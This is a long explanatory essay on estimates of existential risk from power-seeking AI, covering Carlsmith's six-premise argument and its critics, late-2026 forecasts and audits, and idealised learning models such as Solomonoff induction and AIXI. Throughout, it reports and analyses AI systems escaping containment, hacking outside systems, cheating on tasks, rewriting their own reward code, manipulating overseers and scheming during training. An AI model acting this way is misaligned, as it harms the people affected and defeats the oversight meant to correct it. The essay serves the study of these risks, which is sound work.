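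Carlsmith expected that if dangerous systems were still tempting to use, careless developers would deploy them and competitors would follow. He also relied on instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. But a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of humanity losing all its power, so he gave disempowerment only a 40% chance.

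Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. Low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing the individual figures in the report. Small increases in those figures can double their product. For example, increasing each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, 80% to 92% and 40% to 46%) raises the product from 5.1% to 10.3%.

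### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and twelve of them gave probabilities that Carlsmith published. Ten used the premises in a form that allows a direct comparison:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
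| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
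| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, combined several of the premises and put the overall risk above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist, who mostly gave upper or lower limits, put it below 0.001%. The median of all twelve estimates is just under 3%, but the highest is nearly four million times the lowest.

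Breaking the estimate into steps reveals disagreements that the overall figures don't show. Wallace and the software engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, but thought they would very probably do great damage if they arrived and the next two premises also held. The engineer expected the systems to arrive, but thought warnings and corrections would prevent the damage.

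In 2023 Carlsmith also published reviews by superforecasters. Their combined estimates were 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment, 40% for catastrophe and 1% for all six premises being true. No single person could consistently hold these views, because even someone who was certain of the first three premises would get 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.5%. This is not necessarily anyone's mistake, since pooled answers to separate questions need not multiply to the pooled overall answer. But the superforecasters' overall risk estimate is at least double the product of their estimates for the individual premises.

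They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Carlsmith wrote that he had not moved his own estimate far towards theirs.

### Whether a long chain gives too low an answer

Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%, six at 80% gives 26%, and six at 70% gives 12%. The product is right if the conditional probabilities are right, but critics of the method think people tend to set them too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and both Kokotajlo and Soares raised it in their reviews.

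One cause is that people don't properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three bad events has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. On its own, each event has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who multiplies the three figures gets 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5% (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³), because the first bad event is strong evidence that alignment is hard. Once the first has happened, the second has an 82% chance, and once both have happened, the third has an 89% chance.

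Another cause is reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step argument more than about 35%, or a twenty-step argument more than about 12%. The number of steps also depends partly on how the writer chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which builds on Carlsmith's argument, treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, while Carlsmith covers both in his premise about alignment difficulty.

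The product also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Lifland gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario but 35–40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

Soares made a more basic criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he called 5% much too low. Like the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration, he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. This choice of outcome greatly affects the estimate of anyone who gives every step about the same probability. With six steps at 80% each, the risk is 26% if catastrophe requires all six and 74% if survival does.

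Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He also tried a version with only three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. The versions he phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe also imply a risk of about 5%.

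This check is weak, as he admitted, because he already knew the answer he had reached with six steps. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to different versions of the question (a direct question, three steps, six steps, and six steps towards survival) and compare the results.

### Whether a vivid chain gives too high an answer

A detailed story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In one form of this error, the conjunction fallacy, people judge a specific sequence of events to be more probable than a vaguer event that includes it. A reader who has followed Carlsmith through six plausible steps may raise the estimate just because takeover has become easier to imagine.

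Carlsmith had a version of this doubt himself. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that he discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, but only roughly.

One reader took the opposite view, arguing that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot of confidence. Which of the two errors is larger probably depends on the person. Someone who has never considered takeover may be swayed by the story, while a cautious forecaster estimating six probabilities may avoid high numbers. We can't tell whether to raise or lower someone's estimate just from knowing that both biases exist.

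### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability and conclude that none works for extinction from AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but we have no such records of civilisations that built advanced AI. Data on smaller harms don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which is not what people are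 worried about.

A forecaster can also calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict an asteroid's path. No such theory predicts what an AI system will want or how societies will respond to it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A good record can be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions. The results of the 2022 tournament support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since participants' accuracy on short-range questions was not clearly related to their estimates of long-run risk.

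They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected, fairly, that anyone who thinks AI's effect on existential risk is too uncertain to estimate should be just as unsure about the effect of restricting it.

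The main reply is that people who decide without a number still implicitly assume one. Carlsmith similarly writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even if they never state a forecast. Suppose a safety measure would mean giving up 0.1% of everything at stake but would halve the risk of losing it all. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as not worth the sacrifice is acting as if the risk is below 0.2%.

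This reply shows that governments have to judge the risk, but perhaps only roughly. At a threshold of 0.2%, it makes no difference whether the risk is 5% or 30%. At a threshold of 10%, as with a measure that sacrifices 5% of what is at stake, Carlsmith and Lifland would decide differently, and their records don't show which of them to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for measures that sacrifice little and have other benefits. It helps less with a measure that sacrifices a lot, such as a long pause in AI development, whose value depends mostly on how large the risk is.

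Carlsmith thinks his premises are too imprecise to use in a prediction market. He still gave numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" could mean almost anything, whereas people can disagree usefully about a figure such as 5%.

### Estimates in late 2026

In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began with "the most important sentence", which was that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

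He gave numbers a week later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless development slowed.

Constantin (2026) turned the first remark into the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But Christiano had compared two orders of magnitude, and a belief of 5% would also fit his words. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the same 50% as the chance of disaster if everyone presses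 ahead as fast as possible.

In April 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. He gave 46% to the broader outcome of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building AI that made human labour obsolete. If he still believed the 22% and also gave 10% to the next year, he could give only about 13% to all later years, assuming the first passed without a takeover. Since he expects the danger to grow, his overall estimate has probably risen.

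Much of the change concerns dates. Before the Olympiad bet, he gave transformative AI only a 25% chance by 2040. His recent figures also imply a fairly pessimistic view of what happens afterwards. He gives full-speed development a takeover risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of producing superintelligence. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year. Carlsmith's original figures give about a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems and the incentives to build them exist, though superintelligence is a more demanding condition.

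In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the figure but is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which Carlsmith's estimate does not cover.

These figures are for different events and periods. The last column converts each into the constant yearly risk that would produce it. None of these people believes the risk is constant, so the yearly figures are useful only for comparing the sizes of the estimates.

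| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, all six premises | To 2070 | None | 1% | 0.02% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | The same | To 2070 | None | 5% | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | None | More than 10% | More than 0.2% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | None | 22% | – |
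| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI | Ten years | None | More than 10% | More than 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% | The same |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Companies take no proactive steps | About 50% | 21% |

Takeover and extinction are separate outcomes, since AI systems could take over and leave most people alive, and a person could use AI to cause extinction without any AI taking control. Both men's figures are far above the medians from surveys and the tournament. But both have spent years working on the danger, so they are not a representative sample of informed opinion.

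A year without a takeover would be weak evidence against Christiano's forecast, because such a year is only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 10% one. His forecast for superintelligence is easier to test, if companies do not slow down.

### METR's October review

METR had been examining existing systems, while Christiano was estimating the risk from future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit most of the harm. For misalignment that is both unnoticed and pervasive, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit most of the harm.

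In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

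The reason the risk is low matters more for the future than the verdict does. A catastrophe of this kind requires a system that is capable enough, has harmful aims and gets past the safeguards. If the chances are 1% for capability, 20% for harmful aims given capability, and 50% for getting past the safeguards given both, the risk is 0.1%. If the next generation of models is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 10%. METR's judgement about July's models is therefore compatible with Christiano's warning about the next year.

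Capabilities may not stay limited for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Which premises the new evidence bears on

The evidence has changed most for the premises about timelines and incentives. AI systems already meet parts of the definition of an APS system, such as outperforming the best humans in some kinds of research, and companies earn billions of dollars from systems that plan and act for their users. Raising both premises to 100% and keeping the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 figures gives an overall estimate of 9.9%.

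The other figures should probably change too, though. When Carlsmith put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time.

Misbehaviour by AI systems in 2026 is more direct evidence about how hard alignment is. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got onto the internet from May onwards, worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and were hacking other companies by July. All three authors campaign against superintelligence, but the breaches are not in dispute.

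The cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are weaker evidence. Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, which suggests that such incidents were rare, at least among those that a search for internet access can find.

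Carlsmith had predicted incidents of this kind, which he called warning shots. He wrote that if early systems lied, broke out of contained environments or gained unauthorised access to resources, this would be important evidence that alignment methods were failing. But warning shots also give people a chance to correct the problem before a larger failure. If warning shots raise the probability assigned to alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%, the overall estimate rises from 9.9% to 14.8%. If the response also lowers the probability of high-impact failures from 65% to 50%, the overall estimate falls to 11.4%.

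Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in response, to improve safety, but that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on alignment tests. Carlsmith raised the same worry in 2021, writing that punishing a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems might then produce fewer warning shots without being any safer.

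No incident so far has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage, so there is little direct evidence about high-impact failures and none about disempowerment. Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question about values, which we can't resolve by looking at incidents.

The past two years should therefore change the reviewers' estimates by very different amounts. If both became certain that APS systems will exist by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise from 2% to 17%, and the software engineer's from 2% to only 2.5%. Most of their remaining disagreement is about the probability of high-impact failures, which Wallace put at 95% and the engineer at 10%.

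## Solomonoff induction and AIXI as models of a learning machine

Carlsmith had to judge how hard it would be to train systems that don't seek power, because no theory gives the answer. Some researchers have instead reasoned from idealised models of learning. The best known are Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and AIXI, an agent based on it that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed around 2000. Both need unlimited computation, so nobody can run them. But three well-known arguments about dangerous AI rely on these models or on the way they weigh hypotheses.

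### Prediction by weighted vote

Solomonoff induction is a way for a machine to predict the next bit of a string from the bits it has seen. Its hypotheses are computer programs. Any program whose output begins with those bits is a possible explanation, and the next bit it prints is its prediction. A program of *ℓ* bits has a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the matching programs that predict 1, divided by the weight of all matching programs.

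Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, and they stay there while the programs agree. If the 10-bit program then prints 1 for the next bit and the 13-bit program prints 0, the method gives 1 a probability of 8/9, or 89%, and 0 a probability of 11%. If the bit is 0, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one has all the weight.

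*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights by counting, rather than by assuming a preference for simplicity. Suppose all strings of 20 bits are equally likely, and the computer ignores whatever follows the end of a program. Then 1,024 strings begin with the 10-bit program and 128 begin with the 13-bit one, which is again 8 to 1. More strings begin with the shorter program because it leaves more of the 20 bits free to vary.

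The total weight of the programs that fit a string *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−*ℓ*(*p*), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The sum leaves out programs that are only a shorter program with useless bits added. *M* is known as the universal prior.

If a short program generates the data, the method is guaranteed to make few mistakes. *M*(*x*) never falls below 2^−*K* when the program has *K* bits, because that program alone contributes that much. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of half or less, *M*(*x*) at least halves, which can happen at most *K* times. If the 13-bit program generates the data, the method therefore makes at most 13 such mistakes, however long the data run. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar limit for the probabilities assigned to wrong bits, which add up to at most *K* ln 2, or about 9 here.

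The length of a program depends on the programming language, though. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to type one short command that runs ordinary Python code. In general, if an interpreter for language A takes *c* bits to write in language B, translating any program from A to B adds at most *c* bits to its length.

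That constant can be large. If the two programs above took 14 and 11 bits in another language, the odds would be 1 to 8 instead of 8 to 1. Jan Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight to which language to use (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015)). *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a sufficiently poor choice can make the error bound arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter argue, however, that the choice matters only when the data sequence is short, and that one can lengthen it by putting existing scientific knowledge at the start.

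The method can't be computed because calculating *M*(*x*) requires knowing which programs ever print *x*. Some run forever without printing it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. One can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints *x*. The total rises towards *M*(*x*), but nobody can tell how close it is.

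### AIXI

AIXI adds decisions to these predictions. In each cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ, then receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule by which it chooses:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^−*ℓ*(*q*)

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

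- **Σ(*q*) 2^−*ℓ*(*q*)** is Solomonoff's weighting. Each program *q* is a possible world, which takes AIXI's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that print the whole sequence in question, so a program drops out once it contradicts AIXI's experience.
- **[*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ]** is the total reward from now until the last cycle, *m*.
- **The alternating max and Σ** plan ahead. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each max assumes that AIXI will then choose its best action.
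- **arg max** picks the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose the two programs from before are the only possible worlds, and one cycle remains. In the 10-bit world, which has probability 8/9, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 13-bit world, which has probability 1/9, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 5. AIXI maximizes expected utility, with reward as the utility. The left button's expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or 0.89, and the right button's is 1/9 × 5, or 0.56, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 10 in the 13-bit world, its expected reward would be 1.11, and AIXI would press right even though that world is less likely.

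In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but that its major drawback is that it cannot be computed. One formal measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable worlds, giving simpler worlds more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by definition. A crude approximation of AIXI has learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

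Leike and Hutter's 2015 results badly weakened the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent. Choosing a different programming language can make almost any behaviour look best. For example, a language might give a very short program to a world where any departure from a fixed routine means zero reward forever. AIXI would then follow the routine for as long as it brought some reward, and would never discover that the threat was false. The guarantee for prediction does not carry over to action, because AIXI's caution prevents it from collecting the data that would correct its mistake.

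### Interfering with the reward

In AIXI's rule, reward is a number that arrives from outside. In a real machine, some physical process has to deliver it, and a capable agent might take control of that process. Hutter expected that a robot with an AIXI brain would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought it would probably not hack its own reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because it would die and lose its future reward.

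Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the concern into a general argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on the number the camera reads, because the two have always matched. It can find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

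The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when an experiment is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis, about the box, over the one about the camera.
4. The experiment is cheap.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including long-term control of its reward.
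6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, and 1,000 cycles remain. The experiment can lose the agent at most 0.6 in reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 in every cycle, so at even odds the expected gain is about 200. Once the card works, people will want to remove it. The agent could always make its reward slightly more secure by spending more energy guarding the camera, and people need that energy to grow food. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that the result would probably be catastrophic.

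The third assumption is doubtful for systems that learn from human text, since they already have separate concepts of doing a task well and getting a high mark. The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022. AIXI calculates future reward and maximises it. But when a neural network is trained in the usual way, reward only adjusts its parameters, and the trained network need not pursue reward or even represent it. Cohen and his co-authors accept that their argument does not apply to some designs, such as systems that imitate people or plan over only short periods.

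Turner's objection shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow automatically from training with reward, but training can still produce it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by flattery or by faking a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. This is much stronger evidence that such interference is possible than that advanced agents will usually try it, because the behaviour was rare and the researchers had built tasks that encouraged it.

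### A reasoner outside the world

AIXI interacts with its world like someone playing a video game. It sends in actions and gets back observations and rewards, but its computation happens outside the game. A real AI system is part of its world, because it runs on hardware that people can switch off, copy or alter. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI call this problem embedded agency, and discuss part of it in *Embedded World-Models*.

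One difficulty is that a system inside the world is smaller than the world, so it generally can't hold an exact model of everything, let alone compare every possible world and every plan. One reader doubted that this was always true. A world with simple laws may have a description short enough to store, but working out what those laws imply could still take more computation than the system has.

Self-reference is a deeper difficulty. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so they do not include a world that contains AIXI or a second agent like it. Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply in such a world, because it assumes that some program generates the data.

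AIXI also has no reason to treat any object in the world as the machine that computes its actions. It could learn that a low battery tends to come before low reward, but it has no experience of being destroyed. Hutter wrote that an AIXI robot would at first need a teacher to guide it or it would run out of battery, and he left open whether some self-preservation would have to be innate.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. In a 2016 review published by Open Philanthropy, a reviewer accepted that AIXI does not apply to reasoning about one's own reasoning, but doubted that this was an important obstacle. Language models learn about computers, including the kind they run on, from ordinary text, so they do not have AIXI's particular limitation. But no theorem guarantees that their conclusions about themselves are right.

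### Agents inside the hypotheses

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign", meaning that agents inside the hypotheses could manipulate whoever uses it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A short program can describe a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of these universes.
2. Some civilisations there work out that a short program describes their universe, so what happens in it affects the universal prior.
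3. Some of them want to influence other universes, where people use the prior to make important decisions.
4. They simulate those people and arrange for part of their own universe to reproduce the data the people see. The program that contains them then predicts well and keeps its weight.
5. At an important moment they change the output, which changes the prediction and so the decision.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns malicious need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the agents decide to change their behaviour themselves and nobody has to write the change into the program. Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't rule out such a change either. It limits the number of mistakes but not their timing or severity, and one wrong prediction could do serious harm.

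Xu estimates that a universe with such agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe, and perhaps 16 bytes (128 bits) if it runs on the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells that switch on and off. A penalty of 128 bits is large. He then adjusts for the agents focusing on the people they can influence most. Perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which together reduce the penalty by only 30 to 40 bits.

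The argument therefore depends on the malign program also saving bits on locating the camera. An honest program has to describe our universe and then pick out one camera on one planet from everything in it. The agents are looking for important decision-makers, so the malign program doesn't have to specify much of that information. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if picking out the camera takes 300 bits and the agents save 200 of them, the malign program wins easily. If they save only 50, it loses by about 40 bits even after the other allowances.

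Critics also doubt that the agents could control the output. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano assumed they could guess which parts of their universe the program reads. The comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* include an example in which the program has 80 output instructions, each equally likely to write 0, write 1 or do nothing. This gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the agents can't find any clue to the right one inside their universe. Christiano answered that they could send their message through many channels at once. He also argued that a program that reads a camera on Earth needs a strange output rule too, and that far more rules would read something a whole civilisation had built to be read. His reply is reasonable, but it rests on his intuition about which rules are common.

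The blogger Nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the agents live inside a computable program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They could at most simulate people using a practical approximation. Any practical method would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. One commenter replied that agents can influence a process without reproducing it, just as an expert adviser can guess what will impress a government without simulating it. The objection is still strong against applying the argument to real systems, because it gives a specific reason why the approximation would behave differently from the ideal.

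In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before because of embedded agency. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data come from a thinking machine's sensors rather than, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which someone deliberately simulates decision-makers explains the apparent coincidence that the data do come from such sensors, so it gains weight it may not deserve. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the simulating civilisation would have to evolve early, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes.

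Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the same worry arises without Solomonoff induction. Anyone making a pivotal decision might reason that simulations of such moments far outnumber real ones, and then begin to act as the simulators would like. If so, the problem is mainly how to reason about simulations, and changing the method of prediction won't remove it.

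### Counting goals

A more common worry about real systems is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because it wants power later. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* put the probability of this at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are capable of it. One of his reasons was a counting argument:

1. Training selects a model that performs well.
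2. A model with almost any long-term goal could perform well as a way of gaining power later, while only a few goals would lead it to perform well honestly.
3. Without other information, training is therefore more likely to select a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned yes-or-no labels for 1,000 pictures and has to label 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new pictures, and only one is entirely correct. If all were equally likely, the network would do no better than guessing, but real networks do much better.

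Treating possibilities as equally likely also gives different answers depending on how one divides them. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of drawing 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white ones. If every number of black balls is equally likely, the chance of drawing exactly 500 is 0.1%. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, that chance is 2.5%, and the chance of drawing no black balls falls from 0.1% to 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone counting goals has the same problem, because nobody has said what makes two goals different.

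Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or weighted hypotheses by simplicity, which is equivalent by Rathmanner and Hutter's argument. A program that memorises the 1,000 labels needs about 1,000 bits to store them, plus 100 more for arbitrary answers to the new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such programs, with a combined weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a general rule takes 200 bits, it outweighs all of them together by 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1, so this way of counting correctly predicts that learning works.

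This makes counting a defensible method, but it doesn't show that scheming is likely. Suppose an honest goal takes 40 bits to specify, while 1,024 goals suitable for scheming take 30 bits each, plus 15 bits for the reasoning that leads from the goal to good behaviour. The schemers' total weight is 2¹⁰ × 2^−45, or 2^−35, and the honest goal's weight is 2^−40, so scheming is 32 times as likely as honesty. If the reasoning takes 25 bits, honesty is 32 times as likely as scheming.

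Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their rebuttal removes one reason to expect scheming, but an estimate that low needs positive evidence that training favours honest goals. Hubinger's reply clarifies the question, since both sides now need to know which goals are simple *for a neural network*.

### How far neural networks resemble the ideal

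Neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis (2019) studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, which has 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When they repeatedly set its parameters at random, some functions came up many times, and these were mostly simple. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Chris Mingard and colleagues later found that ordinary training reaches particular functions about as often as random sampling would among parameter settings that fit the data.

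This closely resembles the count of 20-bit strings, because many settings of the parameters produce the same simple function, just as many strings begin with the same short program. The finding supports Hubinger's view that one should count the ways of building a function rather than the functions themselves. But the experiments measured the simplicity of small functions and image classifiers, and nobody has a comparable measure for goals.

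Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction by having them predict the output of random programs (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). Larger networks predicted better, and some of the skill carried over to other kinds of sequence. The programs could run for only a limited number of steps, so the networks learned to approximate a limited version of Solomonoff induction.

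The resemblance fails in several ways. One is that a network's architecture makes some simple rules hard to learn. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of a certain letter. A very short program can do this for strings of any length. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did little better than guessing on strings longer than those in training. Models that can write out intermediate steps avoid this failure, but the result shows that a rule with a short program is not necessarily simple for a network.

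What a network learns also depends on the path its training takes. Solomonoff's weights depend only on which programs fit all the data, while a network changes in small steps from its current state. Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a table of modular (clock-style) arithmetic. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to get new ones right. Stopping early would have left a network that had memorised the examples, although a general rule existed. Similarly, a model that picks up an honest goal early in training might keep it even if a schemer's goal were simpler, and the reverse could also happen.

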